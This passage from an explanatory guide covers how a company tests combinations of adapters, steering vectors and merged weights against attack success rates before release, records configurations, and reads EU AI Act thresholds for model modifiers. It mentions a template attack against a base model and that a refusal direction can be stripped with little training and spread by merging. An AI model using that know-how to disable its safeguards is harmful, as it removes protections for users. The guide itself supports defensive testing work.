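The configuration would have failed even without an interaction, because a rate of 14% has an upper bound of about 17%.

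The warm-tone vector had the largest effect alone, so the company changes it first. At half strength, the attack success rate is 16%, which still fails. Without the vector, the rate falls to 11%, with a bound of 14%, and this version passes every other measure too. Since the company has now tried three versions, it retests this one with 400 new requests and gets 10.5%, with a bound of 13%. It releases the two adapters without the vector. It can ask for a warmer tone in the system prompt, but it would have to rerun the tests with that prompt.

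### Rules for release and retesting

Setting the limits in advance stops a company from deciding that 27% is acceptable after it has promised customers a warmer assistant. If it later has a good reason to change a limit, it should record the old limit, the new one and the reason.

Limits on the failure rate should be absolute. A rule that allows each release to be up to 3 points worse than the last would let the failure rate rise by up to 15 points over five releases. Comparing every release with the original base model would prevent that gradual rise, but the base model may already fail too often, as Gemma 2 9B did against the template attack.

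The company should store the test results with a record of the exact configuration. This record should include a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) for each file, the system prompt, decoding and reasoning settings, numerical precision, software versions and judge versions. The server can then check what it has loaded against the record before it answers anyone.

Any new part, strength, order, merging method, base version or deployment setting creates an untested configuration, which should pass the full set of measures before release. The company can use a quick static test to reject a bad change early, but passing that test isn't enough to justify release. If a judge changes, the company should use the new judge to rescore the stored answers, or it may mistake a difference between judges for a change in the model.

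A company that uses a model hosted by someone else may not know when the model changes. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 in long conversations twice, two months apart. The model's name was the same both times, but the ratio of harmful to helpful behavior had flipped. Regular retests are therefore worthwhile even when nothing appears to have changed, though a difference of 2 or 3 points may be only noise.

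The company also needs an approved fallback configuration that has passed the same tests. If a safety adapter fails to load or a checksum doesn't match, the server should switch to the fallback or stop answering, instead of running with the remaining parts. The unmodified base model may lack the medical knowledge that doctors rely on, so it isn't automatically a good fallback.

### When the parts come from different suppliers

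The clinic company's base model, adapters and steering vector could come from four suppliers. Each supplier can take responsibility for its own part, but none has seen the combination. The company that assembles and deploys the combination should therefore be responsible for testing it and deciding whether to release it. Its contracts can require each supplier to name the exact base model version and strengths it tested, describe the training data, share safety results and give notice before changing anything.

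The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indication of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

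If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

Training an adapter falls far below this threshold. One model in the guidelines' examples has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so a third of its training is 6 trillion tokens. Training an adapter for it on 10 million tokens would take at most about 1/600,000 of the threshold. Adding a steering vector or merging existing weights takes no further training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning and minor modifications will fall below the threshold.

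Under the guidelines, a model's cumulative training computation, which helps decide whether it poses systemic risk, includes the computation used to train any weights merged into it. The paragraphs on modifiers don't make clear whether a company that merges in another developer's model must also count that model's training toward its own one-third threshold. If it must, merging in a heavily trained model could put the company over the threshold, even though the merge itself takes almost no computation.

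The amount of computation is a poor guide to safety, because someone can remove a model's refusal direction with almost no training, and a merge can then pass the damage on. A company that stays below the threshold probably doesn't take on the duties of a model provider. But it may still be the provider of the AI system it builds around the model, and that system has separate requirements. The guidelines also do not cover other laws, including those on liability.

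The company's base model may also come without full documentation. The Act normally requires model providers to inform companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limitations, but it exempts many free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. A company that combines open-weight parts may therefore have little to rely on except its own tests.

The Commission uses the interpretation in the guidelines for enforcement, which includes fines from August 2, 2026, although the guidelines are not legally binding. It describes the one-third criterion as mainly forward-looking and says its approach may change as technology and the market develop, so a company should check the current version of the guidelines before relying on the threshold.
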